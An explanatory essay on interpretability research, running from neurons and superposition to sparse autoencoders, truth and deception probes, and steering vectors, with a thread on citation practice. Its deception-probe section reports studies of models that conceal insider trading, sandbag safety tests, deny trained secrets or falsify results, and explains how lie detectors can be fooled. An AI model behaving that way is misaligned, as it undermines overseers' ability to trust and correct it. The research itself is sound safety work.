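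Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by how active they were had almost no effect. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but a 29 per cent drop would only take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28. Since most of the probability remains, it seems too strong to say that these four neurons store the fact.

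By August 2021 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021).

### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

Some of the early examples include words that don't fit the neuron's label. Dalvi and colleagues list the ten words that most activate a "month" neuron, and the sixth is "presidential". The list for a "negation" neuron ends with "appeal". The paper names each neuron after the majority of its words and does not discuss the exceptions.

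Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neuron labels can be misleading. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. To take an invented example, if a neuron's top sentences on Wikipedia all describe battles, a researcher would call it a battle neuron, but its top sentences in a collection of questions from a website might all be about cooking. Neurons in BERT's final layer behaved like this. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that a neuron's apparent concepts in different datasets are entirely unrelated.

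The sentences that most activate a neuron are a small and unusual sample, and they can only show what the neuron responds to among the texts researchers tested. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished between a direction that matches a concept within one dataset and one that matches it everywhere.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the observation of such neurons to three papers from 2020 and 2021, one from the Circuits thread and two from outside it, so this looks like near-simultaneous discovery.

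Superposition is the main explanation for such neurons. A model may need to represent far more features (recognisable properties of the text) than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron and letting the directions overlap a little.

For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

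If the text contains only feature A, the two neurons have the values (1, 0). To read off each feature, the next layer multiplies these values by the feature's direction and adds up the results. It gets 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. If it then sets negative numbers to zero, the readings are exactly right. But if A and B occur together, the neurons have the values (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model detects both features, but only at half strength.

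The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most properties of text are rare. The scheme also makes neurons polysemantic, because the first neuron's value changes whenever any of the three features is present.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions.

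### Sparse probing in decoder models

It was still unclear whether real language models do this. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for evidence in seven decoder models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main tool was the sparse probe, a linear classifier limited to at most $k$ neurons, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had only discouraged their probe from using many. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues could also prove that their method had chosen the best possible set of neurons.

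Their search for a neuron that detects French shows the whole procedure:

1. They took passages from the debates of the European Parliament in several languages.
2. They ran each passage through the model and averaged the value of every MLP neuron over it.
3. They trained probes with $k = 1$ to separate French passages from the rest, which identified the best single neuron.
4. They recorded that neuron's value on every token of a larger collection, to make sure that it responded to French in general and not only to French nouns, for instance.
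5. They fixed the neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

One neuron in the smallest model was active almost only on French text. Removing it raised the model's prediction error on French by 8 per cent and hardly changed the error on other languages. In the largest model, removing the French neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2 per cent. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so a neuron may track French closely without the larger model depending on it much.

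Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to prove that the neuron responds only to French. It also fires on French names in other languages, and it might respond to something so rare that nobody has looked for it. Other neurons were less specific than they first appeared. For example, one that seemed to detect hockey players responded to Canadian things in general.

Compound words gave a very different result. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone, so the model needs to recognise the pair. Using probes, the researchers found many neurons that each appeared to detect one compound perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. But when the researchers added the values of three such neurons, the total separated "social security" from nearly everything else. This works because each neuron responds to different unrelated phrases,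 and only "social security" activates all three strongly.

They believed this to be the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They also tested more generally for superposition. If early layers store many features this way, their neurons should have large input weights and large negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless several signals arrive together. They found this pattern in roughly the first quarter of the layers of every model they studied. Features of the wider context, such as the language of a passage, more often had dedicated neurons in the middle layers.

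Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for which the older method of reading only the top examples would have been misleading. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to many other phrases, none of which would have been visible in those examples. They cite the BERT illusion as an example of this danger.

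### From a neuron to a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, returned to the subject of the 2017 study. They looked for a direction in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia that separates positive text from negative text. To measure the sentiment of a token, they compute

$$s = w \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is the direction. If $w$ is 1 at one coordinate and 0 at all the others, $s$ is simply the value of one neuron. A sentiment neuron is therefore a sentiment direction that happens to line up with a coordinate.

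Tigges and colleagues mention the 2017 neuron in their related-work section and note that it implies a linear representation of sentiment. Yet in their conclusion they list "the existence of a linear representation of sentiment" as one of their two central novel findings, though it was new for transformers at most.

They did learn a good deal that the older study could not have shown. The direction in GPT-2 is spread over many coordinates, so a search for single neurons might have missed it. Five different methods, trained on a few dozen adjectives, found much the same direction. (The cosine similarity between any two was at least 0.73, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score close to 0.)

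They also measured how much Pythia depends on the direction, using film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Erasing the direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent.

Their other main finding, which has no counterpart in 2017, is that the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows and reads it from there later. Erasing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from erasing it everywhere. The 2017 recurrent network carried its estimate of the sentiment forward from one character to the next, so there was little reason to ask where it kept a summary.

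Other results suggest that the direction only partly explains how the model classifies sentiment. Swapping its value between positive and negative reviews reversed the model's classification in 53.5 per cent of cases with the best of the five methods, and in 12 to 17 per cent with the others. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* argues that one direction may not be enough to represent a concept, because the direction researchers find can vary with the data and with how they train the probe. This 2026 paper raises much the same concern about directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had raised about neurons.

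### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes only find features that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for all of them at once, without labels. It takes an activation vector $x$ from a language model, turns it into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and uses the list to rebuild the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and all the columns together are the dictionary. Training minimizes the loss

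$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, so most of them end up at zero. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_j$ and lengthening the columns to match.

Suppose that $x$ is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild $x$ from the first two directions with values of 2 and 2, for a penalty of $4\lambda$, or from the third alone with a value of about 2.8, for a penalty of about $2.8\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with one feature.

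Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the method widely known with *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. They decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer decoder into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Setting the Arabic feature to a high value made the model write Arabic, much as fixing the sentiment neuron's value had made the 2017 model write praise.

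### Older sparse codes

The idea comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes in the 1990s to model the visual system. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied it to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that language software then used to represent words. For each word vector $x_i$ they looked for a sparse code $a_i$ and a shared dictionary $D$ that minimize

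$$\sum_i \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right) + \tau \|D\|^2$$

Apart from the last term, which keeps the dictionary from growing, this is the loss of a sparse autoencoder. The main difference is that Faruqui and colleagues solved for each code separately, while an autoencoder learns a function that computes the code for any new vector.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding in 2016 to explain words with several meanings. They showed that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. They already described the senses as being in superposition. In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues presented SPINE, which applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to BERT's hidden states, where a word's vector depends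 on its context.

| Work | What it decomposes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | word vectors | sparse coding |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | word vectors | sparse coding |
| SPINE, 2018 | word vectors | sparse autoencoder |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT's hidden states | sparse coding |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | MLP neurons of a decoder | sparse autoencoder |

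By 2021 the main parts of the method had all been public for some time, though not in one paper. The 2023 work combined them, applied them to the neurons themselves and tested whether the features affect what the model writes. There was also a theoretical reason to expect the method to work, because superposition predicts that a sparse dictionary larger than the number of neurons should exist. The 2023 work was therefore a substantial extension of the earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it inherits some of the older problems. Sparse autoencoders still assume that features are linear, and checking that a feature has a causal effect still takes a lot of resources. Researchers also dispute whether sparse autoencoders work better than older tools.

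### The citation record

The later papers on neurons and sparse features generally acknowledge the earlier ones:

| Later work | Earlier work | Citation record |
|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues | Radford and colleagues | cited in passing |
| Dalvi and colleagues, Bau and colleagues | Radford and colleagues | cited in passing |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Radford, Dalvi, Bau, Durrani and their colleagues | cited in passing |
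| Gurnee and colleagues | Lakretz and colleagues, Dai and colleagues | omitted from the main text |
| Tigges and colleagues | Radford and colleagues | cited, but the result called novel |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Arora and colleagues | discussed |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | all four older sparse codes | discussed |

*Toy Models of Superposition* traces the idea of superposition in neural networks to Arora and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders also had precursors before 2023. The related-work section of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper that made them famous, gives a short history of dictionary methods from word vectors to Yun's work on BERT.

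Citation practice also improved within the mechanistic community. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, but the sentiment study he later co-authored credits it to Vig's and Geiger's groups.

### Is superposition another name for entanglement?

A critic within the AI safety community argued in 2023 that much of the work on polysemantic neurons and superposition was less new than it seemed, because machine learning researchers had long studied the same problem under the name "entanglement". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2012 how a network's neurons mix the separate factors that explain its input, such as the lighting in a photograph and the object it shows. A large literature on "disentangling" these factors followed. Radford and colleagues belong to this tradition, since their abstract describes what their model learned as "disentangled features".

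On this view, the Circuits researchers renamed a known problem, and two groups ended up working on it separately. The 2020 post that introduced polysemantic neurons mentions the disentanglement literature but cites none of it. The critic made a similar point about a method Anthropic published in 2022, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. Competition between neurons was a familiar idea, and AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used a form of it.

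Whether the two concepts coincide is partly a mathematical question. Take two features, $a$ and $b$, and two neurons with the values

$$n_1 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad n_2 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled, but nothing is compressed. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate, whether or not the features occur together. No rotation can do this in the earlier example, because it has three features and only two neurons. Superposition therefore always produces entanglement, but entanglement can occur without it.

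The two cases also need different remedies. When two features are mixed in two dimensions, researchers can separate them by finding better axes or by training the network so that its neurons line up with the features. Separating three features in two dimensions requires a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons, and it depends on the features being sparse.

The charge of renaming therefore seems fair for polysemantic neurons, which are entanglement observed at the level of a single neuron. It seems too strong for superposition, which is a theory about one cause of entanglement. The word "superposition" was not new either, as Arora's work shows, and the critic counted this as a further precedent.

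Mechanistic researchers have offered several replies. The 2020 post set the older literature aside because most of it studied generative models such as autoencoders. As the critic noted, this is a weak reason, since a classifier can use an autoencoder's features too. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a better reply, crediting Bengio and discussing disentanglement at some length as a related but different problem. Even the critic called its treatment of earlier work much more thorough.

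Another reply, from a reader of the critique, was that reframing an old problem can be valuable in itself. That depends on whether the new framing leads to new predictions. Here it did, because Gurnee and colleagues derived their prediction about weights and biases in early layers from the theory of superposition, and could not have derived it from knowing only that neurons are entangled.

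## Did truth probes and steering vectors repeat earlier work?

Truth probes reused an old technique and had many of its known problems. By 2022, NLP researchers had been training probes on language models for about six years and had described several ways a probe's accuracy can mislead. Alignment researchers then adopted probes to test whether a model internally represents its own statements as true. They mostly did not cite those warnings, and critics soon rediscovered similar problems. Steering vectors developed more gradually, and at least one of the main papers credits its predecessor.

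### Contrast-consistent search

A model may write something false even when its hidden states contain the right answer, for instance because its training rewarded answers that people found convincing. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) aimed to read the right answer from the hidden states without labels, since people may be unable to check the answers of very capable models.

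Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both and record the hidden state at the last token of each. One statement in every pair is true, but the probe is trained without labels showing which.

The two hidden states also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for the "No" states. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

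$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss, the second term, penalizes that. Some invented values show how the terms work together:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
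| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe can't score below 50 per cent.

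The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table leaves out one model, T0, because its training data covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. "Model's answers" means the answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, after a correction for any general preference for one label. PCA is a simpler method that finds the direction in which the two hidden states of a pair differ most.

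| Model | Type | Model's answers (%) | CCS (%) | PCA (%) | Probe with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | encoder | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | decoder | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | both | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | both | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, and more than half of that gain came from T5. PCA did nearly as well without a consistency loss. A CCS probe trained on product reviews also worked about as well on the other datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

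In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seems to have represented correct answers that it did not output. But putting correct answers in front of the question had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

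The critic who had described superposition as a new name for entanglement made a similar complaint about CCS in 2023. The critic argued that "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, and that the paper calls its classifier a probe without engaging with the probing literature. The critic also objected to the word "unsupervised", because the method needs paired true and false statements, and pointed out that others had already done probing without supervision.

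The complaint about citations is correct. The reference list contains none of the probing studies or their critics, even though two of the six models are encoders of the kind those studies examined. Distance from NLP is unlikely to explain the omission, because co-author Dan Klein is a well-known NLP researcher. The complaint about the name is weaker. "Self-supervised" might be more precise, but CCS builds its pairs automatically and nobody has to know which statement is true. The loss function also seems to have been new, so CCS extended probing rather than reinventing it.

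### What was already known about probes

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates that are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second coordinate would be right every time, but changing that coordinate would have no effect on what the model writes.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT used the properties that probes could read from its hidden states. In a method they called amnesic probing, they erased a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

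A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is meant to detect. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which can do well by recognising individual words because many words nearly always belong to the same category. They credit Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing with a longer list of problems, including that probes show correlation and not causation, and that the probe's design and quirks of the dataset can affect the results.

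One proposal is to reverse the probe, so that it predicts the hidden state from a set of known properties. Researchers can then leave out one property and see how much worse the prediction gets. This separates correlated properties better than an ordinary probe does, but it involves no intervention, so it can't show which properties the model uses.

### Truth probes that read something else

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and another kind of truth probe, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements labelled true or false. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. To check whether it generalized, they trained it on statements about several subjects, such as cities and animals, and tested it on statements about another.

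At the fourth layer from the end, the probe classified 82.1 per cent of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it scored 37.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The probe had probably learned something like whether the words of a statement belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement is negated. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated science to only 56.8 per cent.

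CCS did no better. Its accuracy on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation was between 50 and 57 per cent, although its loss was close to zero. In two of the three layers reported, it had learned only which statements contained a negation. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and the paper accepts that a better correction might work.

Their main objection would apply even then. Many properties besides truth meet CCS's consistency requirement. For example, the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to one. Consistency alone therefore can't separate truth from common belief.

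Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general version of this. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether the question mentions bananas, and let the probe give

$$p^+ = h \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The consistency loss is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence loss is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so a probe that detects bananas has a total loss of zero, the best possible score.

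The theorem shows only that such probes exist, but the experiments show that training a linear probe sometimes finds them. In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a decoder model with 70 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly instead.

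In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gives an opinion about each review, and the probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probe may have only detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. In another version, Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics.

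A probe trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods found whichever property stood out most.

Both papers repeat the warning that a probe may detect another property, and add to it. A researcher who suspects that a part-of-speech probe is recognising words can test it on words that occur in two categories, because the right label for each use is known. No such labels exist for what a model believes, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead. The theorem is also new for CCS, though Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a 2019 finding in the disentanglement literature that separating the factors behind data seems impossible without supervision.

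Levinstein and Herrmann also repeat the warning that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. They compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann take the requirement that the model use the information from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding and don't cite Elazar. Neither they nor Farquhar and colleagues tested for use by erasing the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model's answers changed, as Elazar's group had done for grammar.

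### Deception probes

Researchers have since moved from probing for truth to probing for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One pairs true facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other contains short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. They tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

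The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Their forum summary, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

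In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found an error in the published code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deception caught at a 1 per cent false alarm rate to 73.2 per cent. They also examined whether the models in such tests are really lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to say it automatically.

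To address this, they trained 13 models that have a secret, which the models reveal in their written reasoning but deny in their answers. One set believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model reasons that it needs the feminine form and writes "allée", but if asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. In situations that hadn't occurred in training, the best of the gender models acted on their belief 78 per cent of the time.

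The researchers compared several detectors, each retrained for the model under test. "Follow-up" is their own probe, which reads the hidden state while the model answers "did you lie?". "Unrelated questions" is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 questions on other topics. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

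| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe in the first row still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary chat is almost useless for detecting trained lies. A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This kind of bias is hard to avoid, since anyone who verifies a hidden belief has already detected the lie in some way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that judging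 a detector requires claims about what the model believes, which the evidence may not settle.

The most direct test of whether probes detect a property other than truth is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They asked three models factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could succeed on this test by detecting only the role, so they also placed both the true and the false answer after the same role instruction.

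They built three further tests in which truth goes against something it usually accompanies. In the compliance test, for example, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the likelihood test, the false answer is the one the model is more likely to write, and in the belief test, it is what the character privately believes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where 0 means that the probe always ranks the false answer as the more truthful one:

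| Probe | Separate instructions | Same role | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cooney and colleagues, follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

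On the compliance test, almost every older probe gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the right brackets. These probes apparently measure something closer to whether the model is following instructions than to truth. A control task wouldn't have revealed this, because it only detects memorization.

The probe in the last row was trained on the same kind of facts as the one in the first row, plus questions that the model had to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no characters. The researchers expect that other confounding properties remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers came after the same role.

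The role-play results depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie if the normal assistant would contradict it. Under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, the answer is a lie only if the model disbelieves it at that moment, so a probe that follows the character's belief might be right. The compliance test doesn't have this problem, because the model isn't playing a character who believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

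Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The agent was a Gemini model, while the probe read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcript. Such a probe may be useful for auditing, but it can't be reading the agent's beliefs, because it has no access to the agent's hidden states.

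### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

A probe reads a direction in the hidden states, while a steering vector $v$ pushes the model along one:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a probe computes $w \cdot h$, steering changes its reading by $\alpha\, (w \cdot v)$. The text changes only if later layers use that direction.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe add that critics soon noticed that some interesting properties of word vectors did not affect the software that used them. This is much the same as the distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses.

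In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word vectors by applying PCA to the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". In 2022, Burns and colleagues, who cite this paper, applied PCA to the differences between paired statements.

Mario Giulianelli and colleagues went from reading to changing in 2018. They trained a probe on the hidden states of a recurrent model to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. When the probe gave the wrong answer, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

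$$h' = h - \eta \nabla_h L_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the nudge. After the nudge, the model predicted the right verb form more often. For a linear probe, this gradient always points along the probe's direction, so the nudge is effectively a steering vector, except that it requires the right label for each sentence.

Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" for language models in 2022. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and searched for a vector that, when added to its hidden states, made the model write a particular sentence almost word for word. They also changed a sentence's sentiment by adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative text.

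In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues found a way to make steering vectors without a search. Their method, activation addition, runs two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's hidden states as it generates text. In the abstract, they contrast this with past work that had to learn its steering vectors. They were openly extending that work, and the simplification made steering much easier to try.

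Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues combined reading and steering under the name "representation engineering". According to von Klinski and colleagues, the reading method gives the model the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after one to be untruthful, then applies PCA to the differences. The honesty data from Zou's group became one of the training sets for the 2025 deception probes. When von Klinski and colleagues tested the honesty direction as a lie detector, it scored 0.069 on the compliance test, so it too seems to track obedience. Representation engineering combined and scaled up known techniques, and Belinkov publicly complained about how it treated earlier work.

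### Task vectors and function vectors

In October 2023, two groups posted papers with much the same finding within a day of each other. Both used prompts containing a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", and looked for where the model stores the task itself.

Roee Hendel and colleagues took the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run on a prompt without examples. The model then carried out the task on the new word. They called this hidden state a task vector. Eric Todd and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to find a small set of attention heads that carry the task. They added up the average outputs of those heads and inserted the sum, which they called a function vector, into runs on other prompts.

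Neither group could have built on the other's paper, so they made the discovery independently at nearly the same time. The two results also support each other because they come from different methods, one that replaces a whole hidden state and one that adds the output of a few attention heads. The names have caused some confusion because Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had already used "task vector" in 2022 to mean the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task.

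### The citation record

| Later work | Earlier work | Citation record |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | the probing literature | omitted |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | cited in passing |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Hewitt and Liang, Elazar, Belinkov | omitted |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | cited in passing |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Elazar, Belinkov | omitted |
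| Farquhar and colleagues | Levinstein and Herrmann | discussed |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | discussed |
| Turner and colleagues | Subramani and colleagues | discussed |

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 to study the layers of image classifiers. Both 2023 critiques of truth probes credit Alain and Bengio with the method but leave out the later NLP research on its weaknesses.

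## Did later authors fail to cite earlier work?

Some later authors did fail to cite earlier work, for example on attention sinks and truth probes. But it's hard to show that mechanistic interpretability researchers did so more often than others. Most of the complaints came from NLP researchers, whose own field is among the most skewed in science toward citing recent papers. The researchers who named attention sinks were not part of the mechanistic interpretability community.

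### The complaints

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a pattern of rediscovery, not a few cases of carelessness. Later authors can't blame a lack of access, because the ACL publishes its papers online for free.

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six researchers who complained on social media in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that the representation engineering paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say included direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon described a group of language model researchers who "don't meaningfully engage" with ACL papers, and Shauli Ravfogel said others had already published some of the new work. Tim Davidson was both excited and concerned to see the mechanistic community rediscover that networks arrange activations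 along curved shapes. Yoav Artzi thought one newly reported ability of language models was probably not new.

Six posts are too few to show how common the problem was, and Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to illustrate their argument. Belinkov's post is the most useful evidence because it points to a specific paper and gap.

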